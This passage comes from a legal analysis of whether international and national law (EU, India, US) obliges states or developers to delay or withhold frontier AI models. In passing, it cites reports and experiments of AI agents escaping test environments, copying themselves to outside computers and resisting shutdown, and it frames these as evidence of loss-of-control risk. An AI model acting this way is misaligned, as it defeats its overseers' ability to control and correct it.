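A delay by one company can still help if that company is far enough ahead. Epoch AI's estimate suggests that models following the trend would have needed about seven months to match Mythos Preview at developing exploits, and at least three at the low end of the range. A two-month delay is shorter than either, although a particular competitor could be faster than the trend. Withholding a model can also slow competitors down by making it harder to copy its abilities by training other models on its answers. Anthropic has found large-scale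 attempts to do this with its models.

*Alpharma* suggests that a developer could not defeat a duty to withhold just by arguing that the duty is pointless unless it binds everyone. The court upheld the ban on bacitracin zinc even though antibiotic resistance had other sources. The argument would be stronger if an equally capable model were already available to anyone, because a restriction would then be a burden and prevent very little.

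Developers could also agree to wait together. In June, Anthropic was advocating a global, synchronised way to slow frontier AI development, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5*.

Such an agreement could reduce the pressure to release first, but it would not bind a developer that refused to join. Legislation could bind that developer, and at the end of June Anthropic called for strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers.

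## The argument that international law already obliges states to regulate AI

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that states already have a legal duty to regulate AI developers. The three law professors are concerned with human extinction, which they think existing AI laws do not address. No treaty deals with that threat either, so they derive the duty from the precautionary principle and the human right to life. In order, they argue that:

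1. advanced AI might cause human extinction, and nobody can rule this out
2. precaution is a general principle of international law that covers threats to human life as well as to the environment
3. the principle obliges states to act and does not merely allow them to
4. the benefits of AI do not justify waiting when the possible harm is irreversible
5. the right to life obliges states to protect people from threats, including those that private companies create
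6. precaution is part of that obligation, so states must regulate AI before anyone has proved the threat.

They add, more tentatively, that developers should have to prove that their products are safe.

### How much scientists agree about the threat

Most of the evidence for the first step is expert opinion and theory. More than a third of the researchers in a 2022 survey thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Druzin and colleagues explain why the harm might be irreversible. A system more intelligent than its makers might resist being switched off or copy itself across the internet, and it might pursue a harmless-sounding goal in a way that kills people.

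They accept that scientists disagree about whether the threat exists, as well as how likely it is. This makes extinction a hard case for precaution, because the court in *Pfizer* required scientific support for a risk. The 2026 incidents in which AI agents escaped their test environments would help a claimant show that developers can lose control of a model, but they are much weaker evidence of a risk of extinction.

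### Does precaution apply outside environmental law?

States have written precaution into treaties on chemicals and biotechnology, and these treaties protect human health as well as nature. A World Trade Organization agreement on food safety and animal and plant health lets members take provisional measures when scientific evidence is insufficient. Druzin and colleagues add that precaution has always been about people, because the Rio Declaration places human beings "at the centre of concerns for sustainable development".

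States often choose precaution in treaties, but this does not show that it applies where they have not chosen it. The Court of Justice rejected similar reasoning in *Audiolux*, where it held that several specific provisions did not establish a general principle. The Rio Declaration can protect the environment for people's sake without covering everything else that might harm them.

Druzin and colleagues cite the main authorities against them, but in footnotes.

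- ***Hormones* (1998).** The European Community had banned beef from cattle treated with growth hormones. The WTO's Appellate Body said that precaution, at least outside international environmental law, "still awaits authoritative formulation". It added that the principle could not by itself displace the normal reading of a WTO agreement.
- ***Biotech* (2006).** A WTO panel noted that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a principle of general or customary international law. It also found that a general European moratorium on approving genetically modified products had caused undue delay.
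- **Trouwborst (2007).** The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst wrote that in general international law "the reach of the precautionary principle is restricted to the environment".

Support for the principle has grown since then. But the later international decisions that Druzin and colleagues rely on mostly concern the environment, so they do not refute Trouwborst.

In *Artegodan*, the EU court could rely on treaty articles that made environmental and health protection part of every policy. General international law has no equivalent. The right to life is the closest substitute, so the argument depends heavily on the fifth and sixth steps.

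### Must states act, or may they?

Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration uses mandatory language, but it only bars states from using a lack of full scientific certainty as an excuse for doing nothing. Antônio Augusto Cançado Trindade, who was a judge at the International Court of Justice, went further and wrote that precaution could oblige states to act without conclusive evidence. Trouwborst thinks states must act, but only against environmental harm.

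Druzin and colleagues then turn to EU law and quote the definition in *Artegodan*, emphasizing the word "requiring". They cite the judgment three times, to show that precaution extends beyond the environment, that it creates a duty, and that health and safety come before economic interests. They do not mention that the court annulled the Commission's decisions for lack of competence. They also cite *Solvay* without its qualification that authorities must act within their powers.

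These omissions make the EU cases look like stronger support for a duty than they are. But the limit on competence matters less in international law, because a state can normally pass a law to create the powers it lacks. A government could hardly defend its inaction by saying it had never given its regulator authority over AI models.

*Pillbox 38* (2016), in which an e-cigarette company challenged EU rules on its products, is a better EU case for Druzin and colleagues' argument. They read it as requiring action once the authorities know of serious scientific information about potential health risks from a relatively new product. But the Court of Justice was upholding existing rules, so it did not have to decide what would follow if the legislature had done nothing.

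The international lawyer James Crawford described a weaker reading, in which precaution justifies regulation without requiring it. That reading could still help a state defend AI restrictions against a trade complaint. In *Asbestos* (2001), the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that a government may rely in good faith on a respected minority opinion among scientists.

### The benefits of AI

Critics of AI regulation argue that its drawbacks are more certain than the danger it is meant to prevent. The legal scholar John McGinnis, for example, would postpone rules on existential risk until regulators know more, because AI brings substantial benefits now and experts disagree about whether the risk is real.

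Druzin and colleagues reply that Principle 15 calls for "cost-effective" measures. They take this to mean choosing the cheapest way to reach an aim, without requiring the aim itself to pass a cost-benefit test. They also rely on Sunstein's exception for catastrophic risks with unknown probabilities.

The reply works against a critic who would reject any regulation until the probabilities are known, but it does not show that the benefits of every restriction outweigh its drawbacks. A government could accept a duty to regulate and still argue that testing and incident reporting are a better trade-off than keeping useful models from the public.

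### Precaution as part of due diligence

International courts have come closest to a general duty of precaution in decisions about due diligence. Due diligence is an obligation of conduct, so a state must make proper efforts to prevent harm but does not have to succeed.

The first of these decisions was *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011), an advisory opinion from the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS). It covered the duties of states that sponsor companies to look for minerals on the deep seabed. Mining regulations had already turned the non-binding Principle 15 into an obligation for these states. The Chamber held that precaution was also part of their general duty of due diligence, even where the regulations did not apply.

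A sponsoring state breaches that duty if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks". The duty is stricter for riskier activities, so extracting minerals calls for more care than searching for them.

This threshold is well below proof, which makes the opinion attractive to people worried about AI. However, the states had chosen to sponsor the companies, and the companies had to submit an environmental assessment when they applied for approval of a plan of work. International law has no similar system for AI models. The Chamber also saw only a "trend" towards making precaution part of customary law, which binds states without a treaty.

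ITLOS (2024) applied the same approach to climate change at the request of a group of small island states. It advised that greenhouse gas emissions pollute the sea and that states must apply precaution when they regulate them. The law of the sea convention does not mention precaution, but the tribunal found it implicit in the definition of pollution, which covers potential harm.

This resembles the Artegodan reasoning, since the tribunal derived precaution from a text that does not state it. Unlike the court in Artegodan, however, the tribunal kept the principle within the convention's subject.

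Under the 2024 opinion, due diligence requires states to have legislation, administrative procedures and enforcement, and to supervise private companies. The tribunal called the standard for greenhouse gases "stringent", but it relied on broad scientific agreement about severe harm. No such agreement exists about extinction by AI. According to the case note *Request for an Advisory Opinion*, the opinion does not make clear what the obligations require or how a court could assess compliance.

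In July 2025 the International Court of Justice gave its own advisory opinion on climate change, which Druzin and colleagues do not discuss. The opinion supports their argument in some respects. The court adopted the test of "plausible indications" and agreed that precaution is part of due diligence in preventing environmental harm. It also held that states must actively look for the scientific information they need, so a government cannot avoid the duty by choosing not to investigate.

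In other respects the opinion weakens the second and third steps. The court treated precaution as a guide to interpreting and applying other rules, and said that within the climate treaties it is not a standalone obligation. The court also used softer wording for weaker evidence. States "are required" to act on reliable scientific evidence of a risk of significant harm, but when the evidence is uncertain they "should" not refrain from or delay preventive action.

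A claimant could therefore use precaution to make an existing duty more demanding, but would first need a duty that covers AI. The customary duty in the 2025 opinion is to prevent significant harm to the environment, and most frontier AI risks do not fit that description.

### The right to life

Human rights treaties, such as the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR), forbid states from taking life arbitrarily. They do not bind companies directly, as Druzin and colleagues accept. But states must also take positive steps to protect people's lives, whether the threat comes from a company, a disease or a natural disaster. This duty could cover AI even if the threat has no connection to the environment.

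The difficulty is how certain the threat has to be. In *Osman* (1998), a case about police protection, the European Court of Human Rights asked whether the authorities knew or ought to have known of a "real and immediate risk" to particular people. A disputed threat to everyone at an unknown date would probably not meet this test.

Druzin and colleagues argue that a broader test applies to dangers to society at large. Their main source is General Comment 36 (2019), which interprets the right to life and was issued by the UN Human Rights Committee, the body that monitors the ICCPR. Under the comment, states must respond to "reasonably foreseeable threats", and can breach the right even if nobody dies. The comment also endorses precaution, but in a passage about environmental damage, climate change and unsustainable development. A 2017 opinion of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights likewise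 links precaution to the right to life in cases of possible environmental damage.

The decisions on actual complaints give less support to a duty based on uncertain threats.

| Case | Threat | What people knew beforehand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Öneryıldız v Turkey* (2004) | Methane at a rubbish tip close to homes | An expert report had warned of an explosion | Breach of the right to life, after an explosion killed residents |
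| *Budayeva v Russia* (2008) | Mudslides in a mountain town | Specialists had warned the authorities | Breach of the right to life |
| *Tătar v Romania* (2009) | Cyanide at a gold mine | The chemical was known to be toxic, but its effects on local people's health were uncertain | Breach of the right to private and family life |
| *Billy v Australia* (2022) | Rising seas around low-lying islands | The islanders feared that their homes would be uninhabitable in 10 to 15 years | Breach of other rights, but not of the right to life |

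People had already died because of the rubbish tip, and the authorities had received a warning, although Druzin and colleagues describe the danger as not yet having materialised. The case is better evidence of a duty to prevent known dangers than of a duty to take precautions against uncertain ones.

*Tătar* is more useful to proponents of this argument, because the European Court of Human Rights relied on the Rio Declaration's version of the precautionary principle. Romania had not seriously evaluated the mine's risks or informed the public. A similar ruling on AI would support a duty to test models and publish the results, but it would not establish that a government has to stop a release.

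Some courts have linked human rights and precaution without fully combining them. The International Court of Justice listed both among the law relevant to climate change. ITLOS had earlier called climate change an existential threat that raises human rights concerns. However, *Stringent Due Diligence Duties of Cooperation and Assistance to Climate Vulnerable States*, published on EJIL: Talk!, notes that the tribunal did not use human rights law to interpret states' duties of cooperation and assistance.

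The fifth step is therefore sound in general, and the sixth is a reasonable proposal for developing the law. Whether a threat that experts dispute is "reasonably foreseeable" remains open.

### The burden of proof on developers

Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that a reversed burden of proof has "not yet received sufficient international support". They still argue that states should not authorise AI products until their potential adverse effects, including any threat to human existence, are "fully understood".

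Proponents cite three main precedents. The UN General Assembly's World Charter for Nature (1982) says that activities should not proceed when their potential adverse effects are not fully understood. Under a 1992 treaty on the north-east Atlantic, states that wanted to keep the option of dumping certain radioactive waste at sea had to report studies showing that this would not be hazardous. In a 1995 dissent about French nuclear tests, Judge Weeramantry reasoned that the party creating a danger often holds the information about it.

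None of these establishes a general rule. The Charter is a non-binding resolution on nature, the treaty made a specific arrangement for one kind of waste, and Weeramantry was in the minority. In *Pulp Mills* (2010), a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay about factories on a shared river, the International Court of Justice said that precaution might help to interpret the treaty between the two countries, but that this did not mean precaution "operates as a reversal of the burden of proof".

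The proposed standard is also too strict. Nobody fully understands the potential effects of a new general-purpose technology, so a state that applied the standard literally could never authorise a frontier model. Weeramantry's reasoning better supports a narrower rule that requires developers to give regulators their test results and access to their models.

### From regulating AI to withholding a model

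If every step of the argument succeeded, states would have a duty to regulate AI. Druzin and colleagues leave the form of regulation to later work, so they do not establish a duty to withhold any particular model.

The argument's strongest support for a duty to delay or withhold frontier AI comes from human rights cases. The European Court of Human Rights expects states to have rules on the "licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision" of dangerous activities. Under an AI licensing system, a regulator could refuse a licence and keep a model off the market. But the court leaves states considerable freedom to choose how they protect people, so a government could argue that mandatory testing and monitoring were enough.

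Under the 2024 ITLOS opinion, states must meet a "stringent" standard of due diligence, but they do not have to end greenhouse gas emissions immediately. This was partly because gases already in the atmosphere would continue to cause harm, a reason that does not apply to an unreleased model. The opinion still shows that a duty of stringent due diligence is not the same as a prohibition.

International courts can sometimes order restraint while a dispute continues. In the *Southern Bluefin Tuna* cases (1999), ITLOS could not resolve the scientific disagreement about the fish stock, but it ordered Japan, Australia and New Zealand to keep to agreed catch limits and restricted experimental fishing. An arbitral tribunal later found that it had no jurisdiction and revoked the order. The case gives some support to a temporary pause on frontier AI, but ITLOS could use limits the states had already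 agreed, and no such limits exist for frontier AI.

A duty to cooperate would be easier to establish than a duty to withhold. In the *MOX Plant* case (2001), about a nuclear facility on the Irish Sea, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that "prudence and caution" required Ireland and the United Kingdom to exchange information about risks. States with frontier developers could similarly share test results and warn each other about dangerous incidents. Such cooperation would reduce the pressure on one state to act alone while developers elsewhere continue.

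**Example – two governments and the same warning**

Researchers in several countries have published experiments in which advanced models copy themselves to outside computers and resist being shut down. Experts disagree about whether this could ever threaten human survival.

The first government hosts two frontier developers. It has no law on AI safety, has not asked its scientists to examine the experiments and gives no reason. If due diligence covers AI, the government is probably in breach, because it has disregarded plausible indications of a risk.

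The second government requires developers to test for this behaviour, report incidents and reduce serious risks. After examining the experiments, it allows a new model onto the market with extra monitoring. A claimant who argued that the government should have withheld the model would have a weak case, because the government investigated the risk and acted on it.

The EU is closer to the second government. Druzin and colleagues say its AI Act does not confront the risk of human extinction. But the Commission treats models that escape human control as a systemic risk, which developers must assess and mitigate. The EU could therefore argue it has already met the duty, even though the Act does not mention extinction.

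### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has drawn up the first binding international treaty on AI, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. Article 16(4) comes closer than the older treaties to addressing whether states must withhold AI. If a party considers certain uses of AI systems incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, it must assess whether they call for a moratorium, a ban or another measure.

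The article requires a state to assess the need for a ban, and the state itself decides whether a use is incompatible. A government that examined the matter properly and decided against a moratorium would therefore comply. The article also concerns particular uses of AI systems, whereas a frontier model may have thousands of uses.

Druzin and colleagues cite Article 16(4) to support placing the burden of proof on developers. The article is weak support for this because it does not require developers to prove anything.

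The convention also lets states choose whether to apply its main obligations to private companies or address the risks in other ways. According to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, Norway has chosen to apply the obligations directly, while Ukraine will take other measures. The EU will implement them through the AI Act, so ratification is unlikely to add much to what EU law already requires of developers.

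The convention is not yet in force. It has 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, but only the EU has ratified it, on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states (*Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). The EU is not a member state, so its ratification does not count towards those three.

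### Who could enforce the duty?

Druzin and colleagues chose human rights law partly because it has courts and committees that can hear complaints. But these bodies have the least reach over the United States and China, the countries that matter most for frontier AI. The United States has not accepted the ICCPR's procedure for individual complaints or ratified the American Convention on Human Rights, and China has not ratified the ICCPR. Neither country belongs to the European human rights system.

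A claimant could sue a European state, but the judgment would not bind the government of a developer based elsewhere. Druzin and colleagues partly address this problem by arguing that the right to life is also customary law, and that a state must prevent activities on its territory from endangering people abroad. Another state could in theory rely on that duty against the United States or China, but it would still need a court with jurisdiction, which usually depends on both states' consent.

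The argument may have more influence outside court. Druzin and colleagues expect that a recognised obligation would put pressure on governments and damage the reputation of those that ignore it. That pressure would be greater if states agreed on what the obligation requires.

Others want new international arrangements instead of a duty inferred from existing law. Founding Fuel's *Why AI Needs a New Safety Architecture* (2026) describes a report that proposes a global compact on extreme AI risks, including cyber escalation, biological threats and loss of human control. The compact could specify which models it covers and when a developer must wait, details a court would struggle to infer. But states would first have to agree on it, and it would bind only those that joined.

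## India and the United States: two opposite ways of reading a narrow provision

International courts have little authority over the governments that host frontier developers, so national courts matter more. India's Supreme Court has gone further than the EU courts in deriving duties from general provisions, while the US Supreme Court is often unwilling to read such provisions as granting even a power to act.

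### The tanneries of Tamil Nadu

The Supreme Court of India's *Vellore Citizens Welfare Forum vs. Union of India & Ors* (1996) concerned pollution from tanneries in Tamil Nadu, where more than 900 operated in five districts. Many discharged untreated waste onto fields and roadsides and into waterways, and it ended up in the Palar, the river that supplied local people with water. A preliminary university survey found that nearly 35,000 hectares of farmland had become partly or completely unfit for crops. Another survey, covering 13 villages, found that 350 of 467 wells were polluted.

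Officials had spent about ten years trying to persuade the tanneries to treat their waste, but by January 1992 only 33 of the 584 in one district had built a treatment plant. A citizens' group petitioned the Supreme Court directly under Article 32 of the Constitution, which lets people ask the court to enforce their fundamental rights. The court monitored the tanneries for almost five years and ordered many to close before giving its final judgment.

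### Where the Indian court found the principle

The court held that precaution was part of India's environmental law, and gave several reasons.

- **The Constitution.** Article 21 protects life and personal liberty. Articles 47 and 48A direct the state to improve public health and protect the environment, and Article 51A(g) gives citizens a duty to protect nature.
- **Legislation.** India had passed laws on water pollution, air pollution and the environment in general.
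- **International law.** The court considered sustainable development part of customary international law, and precaution an essential feature of it. Indian courts apply customary rules that do not conflict with domestic law.
- **Common law.** India inherited from England a right to a clean environment. The court quoted the jurist William Blackstone, who listed a tanner's trade among his examples of a nuisance.

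None of the constitutional articles or statutory provisions that the court quoted names the precautionary principle. Articles 47 and 48A are also "directive principles", which Article 37 bars courts from enforcing. The claim about customary law was ambitious for 1996, since an international tribunal still saw only a "trend" in that direction 15 years later. The Environment (Protection) Act 1986 gave the court firmer support, because it let the central government take whatever measures it considered necessary and close a polluting industry.

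The court's definition of precaution has three parts. Government and statutory authorities must "anticipate, prevent and attack" the causes of environmental damage. When they face a threat of "serious and irreversible damage", they may not cite scientific uncertainty to postpone measures. The developer or industrialist bears the "onus of proof" to show that an activity is environmentally benign.

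The second part follows Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, but it requires the damage to be both serious and irreversible, and it leaves out the condition that measures be cost-effective. Principle 15 contains nothing like the third part, and the court did not explain where that part came from.

The court did not need to reverse the burden of proof to decide the case, because government scientists had tested the wells and the river and found the water unfit to drink. *Vellore* is therefore a strong precedent on what an Indian court can order, but it gives little guidance on how much evidence a court needs before acting on an uncertain risk.

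### What the court ordered

The final judgment suspended the earlier closure orders and gave the tanneries until 30 November 1996 to install pollution controls. Any tannery without the pollution control board's consent by 15 December had to close. The court also fined each tannery 10,000 rupees and ordered polluters to compensate local people and pay to restore the land and water.

Under section 3(3) of the Environment Act, the central government "may" set up an authority with powers to control pollution if it considers this necessary or expedient. Ten years after the Act was passed, the government had not done so, and the judges complained that the courts were doing the authority's work. They ordered the government to create the authority by 30 September, give it the power to close factories, and have it apply the precautionary principle.

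A claimant who wanted the European Commission to restrict an AI model would similarly need a court to read "may" as "must". The Indian court did so with little discussion of the wording, but it had evidence of severe harm and a long record of official inaction.

| Point | *Artegodan* | *Vellore* |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A treaty article that names precaution | General provisions on life, health and the environment, and international law |
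| Scope of the principle | Health, safety and the environment in all EU policies | Environmental law |
| Burden of proof | On the authority, once a medicine has its authorisation | On the developer or industrialist |
| Missing or unused powers | The court annulled the measure because the Commission lacked competence | The court ordered the government to create an authority and give it powers |

Unlike *Artegodan*, *Vellore* did not extend precaution beyond the environment, so a claimant concerned about AI-enabled cyberattacks would still have to argue that the principle covers them.

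### How later Indian courts used Vellore

In *A.P. Pollution Control Board Vs. Prof.M.V.Nayudu (Retd.) & Others* (1999), the Supreme Court of India applied the precautionary principle to a proposed factory. A company wanted to produce castor oil in a prohibited area near lakes that supplied drinking water, and the pollution control board had refused permission. The court explained the reversed burden of proof in more detail, but sent the scientific questions to an expert body because judges were poorly equipped to answer them. In 2000 it ruled against the factory.

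The court limited the reversed burden in the same year. In *Narmada Bachao Andolan* (2000), a case about a large dam, the majority held that the burden applied to polluting projects whose effects were unknown. The effects of a dam were known, so the ordinary rules applied. In *G. Sundarrajan* (2013), the court allowed the Kudankulam nuclear power station to go ahead with safety conditions, relying heavily on the government's experts.

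In 2010 India's parliament required a new environmental court, the National Green Tribunal, to apply the precautionary principle. This gave the principle a statutory basis, but again only for environmental disputes.

The Indian case closest to a dispute over new technology shows how unpredictable the precautionary principle can be. In 2024 two Supreme Court judges disagreed about the government's conditional approval of genetically modified mustard. Justice Nagarathna thought the approval infringed the principle, while Justice Karol would have allowed field trials to continue under strict safeguards. The case went to a larger bench.

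### The benzene case: finding a significant risk first

In 1978 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) lowered the limit on workers' exposure to airborne benzene, an industrial solvent, from 10 parts per million to 1, according to *Assessing Regulatory Costs and Benefits*. Scientists knew that benzene caused cancer at high exposures. OSHA reasoned that nobody had shown any level to be safe, so the limit should be as low as was feasible for industry.

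In *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court set aside OSHA's new limit, though no single opinion had a majority. As the Washington Legal Foundation (2020) explains, the leading opinion held that OSHA first had to find that "a significant risk of material health impairment exists". The plurality drew this requirement mainly from the Act's definition of a safety standard, which called for measures "reasonably necessary or appropriate to provide safe or healthful employment".

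The leading opinion thus drew an important rule from a short phrase, much as the EU court did in *Artegodan*. But the EU court widened the reasons for which authorities can act, while the American justices added a condition that an agency must meet before acting.

The condition does not require certainty. OSHA could use cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them, and could require monitoring and medical tests even where exposure was below the limit. It eventually estimated the risk and adopted the limit of 1 part per million in 1987.

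The test can also support a decision not to act. A U.S. Department of Justice court brief describes OSHA's 1985 decision on dust in cottonseed oil mills. Medical experts agreed that the dust had biological effects similar to those of cotton textile mill dust, and unanimously recommended medical surveillance of the workers. OSHA still found too little evidence that workers faced a significant risk which lower exposure limits could substantially reduce. In *Alpharma*, by contrast, evidence about similar antibiotics was enough for the EU court to uphold a complete ban.

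### Elephants in mouseholes and major questions

*Whitman v American Trucking* (2001) concerned national air quality standards, which the Clean Air Act required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set at levels that protect public health with "an adequate margin of safety". The Supreme Court rejected industry groups' argument that other, more modest words in the Act let the agency consider costs. It said that Congress does not change the basic details of a regulatory scheme in vague or minor provisions, or "hide elephants in mouseholes".

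Lawyers now quote this phrase mostly against regulators, but in *Whitman* it protected a strict health rule. Congress itself had required a margin of safety as a precaution, and the court enforced that requirement without allowing the agency to weigh costs. EU proportionality law is less strict about excluding costs.

The court went further in *West Virginia v EPA* (2022), which concerned carbon emissions from power stations. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims a power of vast economic and political significance needs clear authorisation from Congress, not just a plausible reading of unclear words. The EPA's power to identify the "best system of emission reduction" therefore did not let it force a national move away from coal.

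In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to the president's powers. A 1977 emergency powers law let him "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property, and he had used it to impose tariffs on nearly all U.S. trading partners. The court held 6–3 that the law did not authorise tariffs.

Only three justices relied on the major questions doctrine. They rejected an exception for emergencies and cited an earlier ruling that OSHA's mandate to ensure "safe and healthful working conditions" did not let the agency require vaccination for 84 million people. Three others reached the same result by reading the statute in the ordinary way.

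Law professor Ronald Levin therefore thinks the major questions doctrine may matter less than it seemed to (*The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine*, The Regulatory Review, 2026). This would not much help someone who wanted to block an AI model. The tariffs failed under both approaches, and a claimant who relied on a few general words would have to persuade justices who use either one.

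### Applying these rules to frontier AI

Suppose the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, used its power over "unfair" business practices to stop developers from releasing frontier models without its approval. The economic stakes would be enormous, the agency would be using an old law in a new way, and Congress has not set up a licensing system for AI. In the major questions cases, the Supreme Court treated similar facts as reasons to doubt that an agency had the power it claimed.

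A power to restrict foreign transactions is easier to defend. The emergency law at issue in *Learning Resources* expressly let the president "prevent or prohibit" certain dealings in foreign property, and the court distinguished such measures from tariffs. The export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026 also concerned access by foreign nationals. A ban on releasing a model to Americans would need a different source of authority.

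A duty would be harder to establish than a power. In *Heckler v Chaney* (1985) the US Supreme Court held that judges generally cannot review an agency's decision not to take enforcement action. In *Norton v Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004) it held that a claimant can compel an agency to act only if the law requires a specific action. A general instruction to protect consumers would not meet that test.

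Claimants must also show that they have suffered, or are about to suffer, a concrete injury. Someone who fears that a model might one day contribute to a catastrophe would find this difficult, as would a similar claimant in the EU courts.

### Massachusetts v EPA: when an American agency had to respond

*Massachusetts v EPA* (2007) shows that American courts can sometimes require an agency to deal with an uncertain risk. Environmental groups had asked the EPA to regulate greenhouse gases from new vehicles. The agency refused, saying it had no power to do so and regulation would be unwise anyway, partly because of scientific uncertainty. Massachusetts and other states joined the challenge to that refusal.

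The Supreme Court ruled against the agency by five votes to four. It held that greenhouse gases fitted the Clean Air Act's broad definition of an air pollutant, even though Congress probably did not have them in mind. The Act said that the agency "shall" set standards for pollutants that, in its judgment, contribute to pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare". The agency could not refuse to set standards for policy reasons unrelated to that judgment. It could rely on scientific uncertainty only if the uncertainty was too profound to allow a reasoned judgment.

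The court required the agency to address the statutory question or give a reason based on the statute for not doing so, but did not order it to limit emissions. That requirement is close to the duty of careful examination that Donati finds in EU law.

A future AI statute could support a similar claim. If Congress said that a regulator "shall" restrict models that may reasonably be expected to endanger the public, the regulator could not ignore evidence about a particular model. But the claimant in *Massachusetts* did not have to derive precaution from a general principle, because Congress had written it into the Act.

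### New York removes its release prohibition

In the United States, state legislatures have enacted most of what a court would otherwise have to infer. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2025), which Governor Hochul signed in December 2025, directly prohibited some releases. The New York State Senate's amending bill repealed and replaced that text.

| Point | Version signed in December 2025 | Amended version |
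|---|---|---|
| Release of a dangerous model | Prohibits deployment that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Contains no such prohibition |
| Meaning of "deploy" | Using a model, or making it available to others, apart from training, evaluation and legal compliance | Making a model available to a third party, apart from development and evaluation |
| Safeguards | Requires appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk | Requires the developer to write, publish and follow its own safety framework |
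| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Who can sue | The attorney general, who can also seek an injunction | The attorney general, for a civil penalty |

Before the change to "deploy", the prohibition could have covered a company's internal use of a model, for example to write its software.

The amended Act's introductory findings warn that advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks unless developers use "careful diligence and reasonable precaution". A claimant might argue that this wording creates a duty to withhold dangerous models, but the argument would almost certainly fail. The legislature had just removed an express prohibition, and the Act gives private claimants no right to sue for violations.

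The duty to follow a safety framework gives more support for a duty to withhold a model. If a developer commits in its framework not to release a model above a certain level of risk, releasing one anyway could lead to a penalty. However, the developer chooses that level and can change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

The Act leaves duties under other laws in place, so people harmed by a model could still sue its developer for negligence. American judges have long developed duties of care through such lawsuits. But these suits usually follow an injury and lead to compensation, so they are a weak way to stop a release.

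### California's law and federal proposals

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, takes a similar approach. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), large developers must implement and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes a large developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million, and a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Developers in California have 15 days to report a serious safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger, while New York normally allows 72 hours.

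Cooley notes that neither law requires an independent audit. California had considered a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have prohibited releases that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argued that a national law should go further than California's. It praised New York's original duty not to release models with unreasonable catastrophic risks, and wanted federal agencies to have the power to set binding standards. The criticism is reasonable, since a company can comply with a disclosure law while accepting a risk that others would not.

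Congress could ban releases in clear terms. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a proposal that would prohibit developers from deploying certain models, including open-source ones, unless they joined a government testing programme. The penalty would be at least $1 million a day. A court could enforce such a rule without relying on the precautionary principle.

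For now, federal policy is to limit state AI laws. The White House has tried to do this through lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes a one-page document with four layers of checks on the companies, including reviews by outside evaluators and independent board-level oversight. The document also refers vaguely to future laws or regulations.

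The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", creates no legally binding rules, as Kanchwala (2026) points out in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. The reported commitments concern how companies supervise themselves and do not oblige them to delay or withhold a model that an auditor considers dangerous. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the accord but told reporters it was only "a start".

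The accord could still produce useful evidence. If an outside evaluator warned a company about a model and the company released it anyway, the warning might help an injured person prove negligence.

### Why the two countries differ

India's Constitution gives judges a stronger basis for requiring precaution than the US Constitution does. Article 21 forbids the state to deprive people of life except by lawful procedure, and India's Supreme Court has read it to include a right to clean air and water. The US Constitution also protects life, but in *DeShaney* (1989) the US Supreme Court held that it does not generally require the state to protect people from private violence. An American claimant therefore cannot rely on the constitutional duty that supports precaution in India.

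Judges in the two countries also see their role differently. The Indian Supreme Court accepts public interest petitions from people who have not suffered personally, appoints experts and supervises officials for years. In *Vishaka* (1997), a year after *Vellore*, it issued binding rules on sexual harassment at work that would apply until parliament legislated. It relied partly on an international convention, so an Indian court might be willing to fill a gap in AI law too.

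American federal judges are more likely to leave a gap in a statute for Congress to fill. Since *Loper Bright* (2024), they have also stopped deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, so a regulator cannot fill the gap simply by interpreting its powers broadly.

The Indian approach can protect people when officials have failed for years to use powers they already have. But it may leave a few judges to design a regulatory system, with little democratic control and limited technical knowledge. The American approach leaves those decisions to elected legislators, but offers little help if they do not act before a serious harm occurs.

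**Example – one petition in two countries**

Independent tests suggest that an AI model helps beginners make a toxin. Experts disagree about the tests, and neither India nor the United States has a law that restricts the model. Campaigners in each country ask a court to stop the developer from offering the model until the developer proves it is safe.

In India, the campaigners could petition the Supreme Court by arguing that the model threatens the right to life. The court might appoint experts, order the government to examine the model and require the developer to produce evidence. It could instead leave the matter to the government's own experts, as it largely did with the Kudankulam power station.

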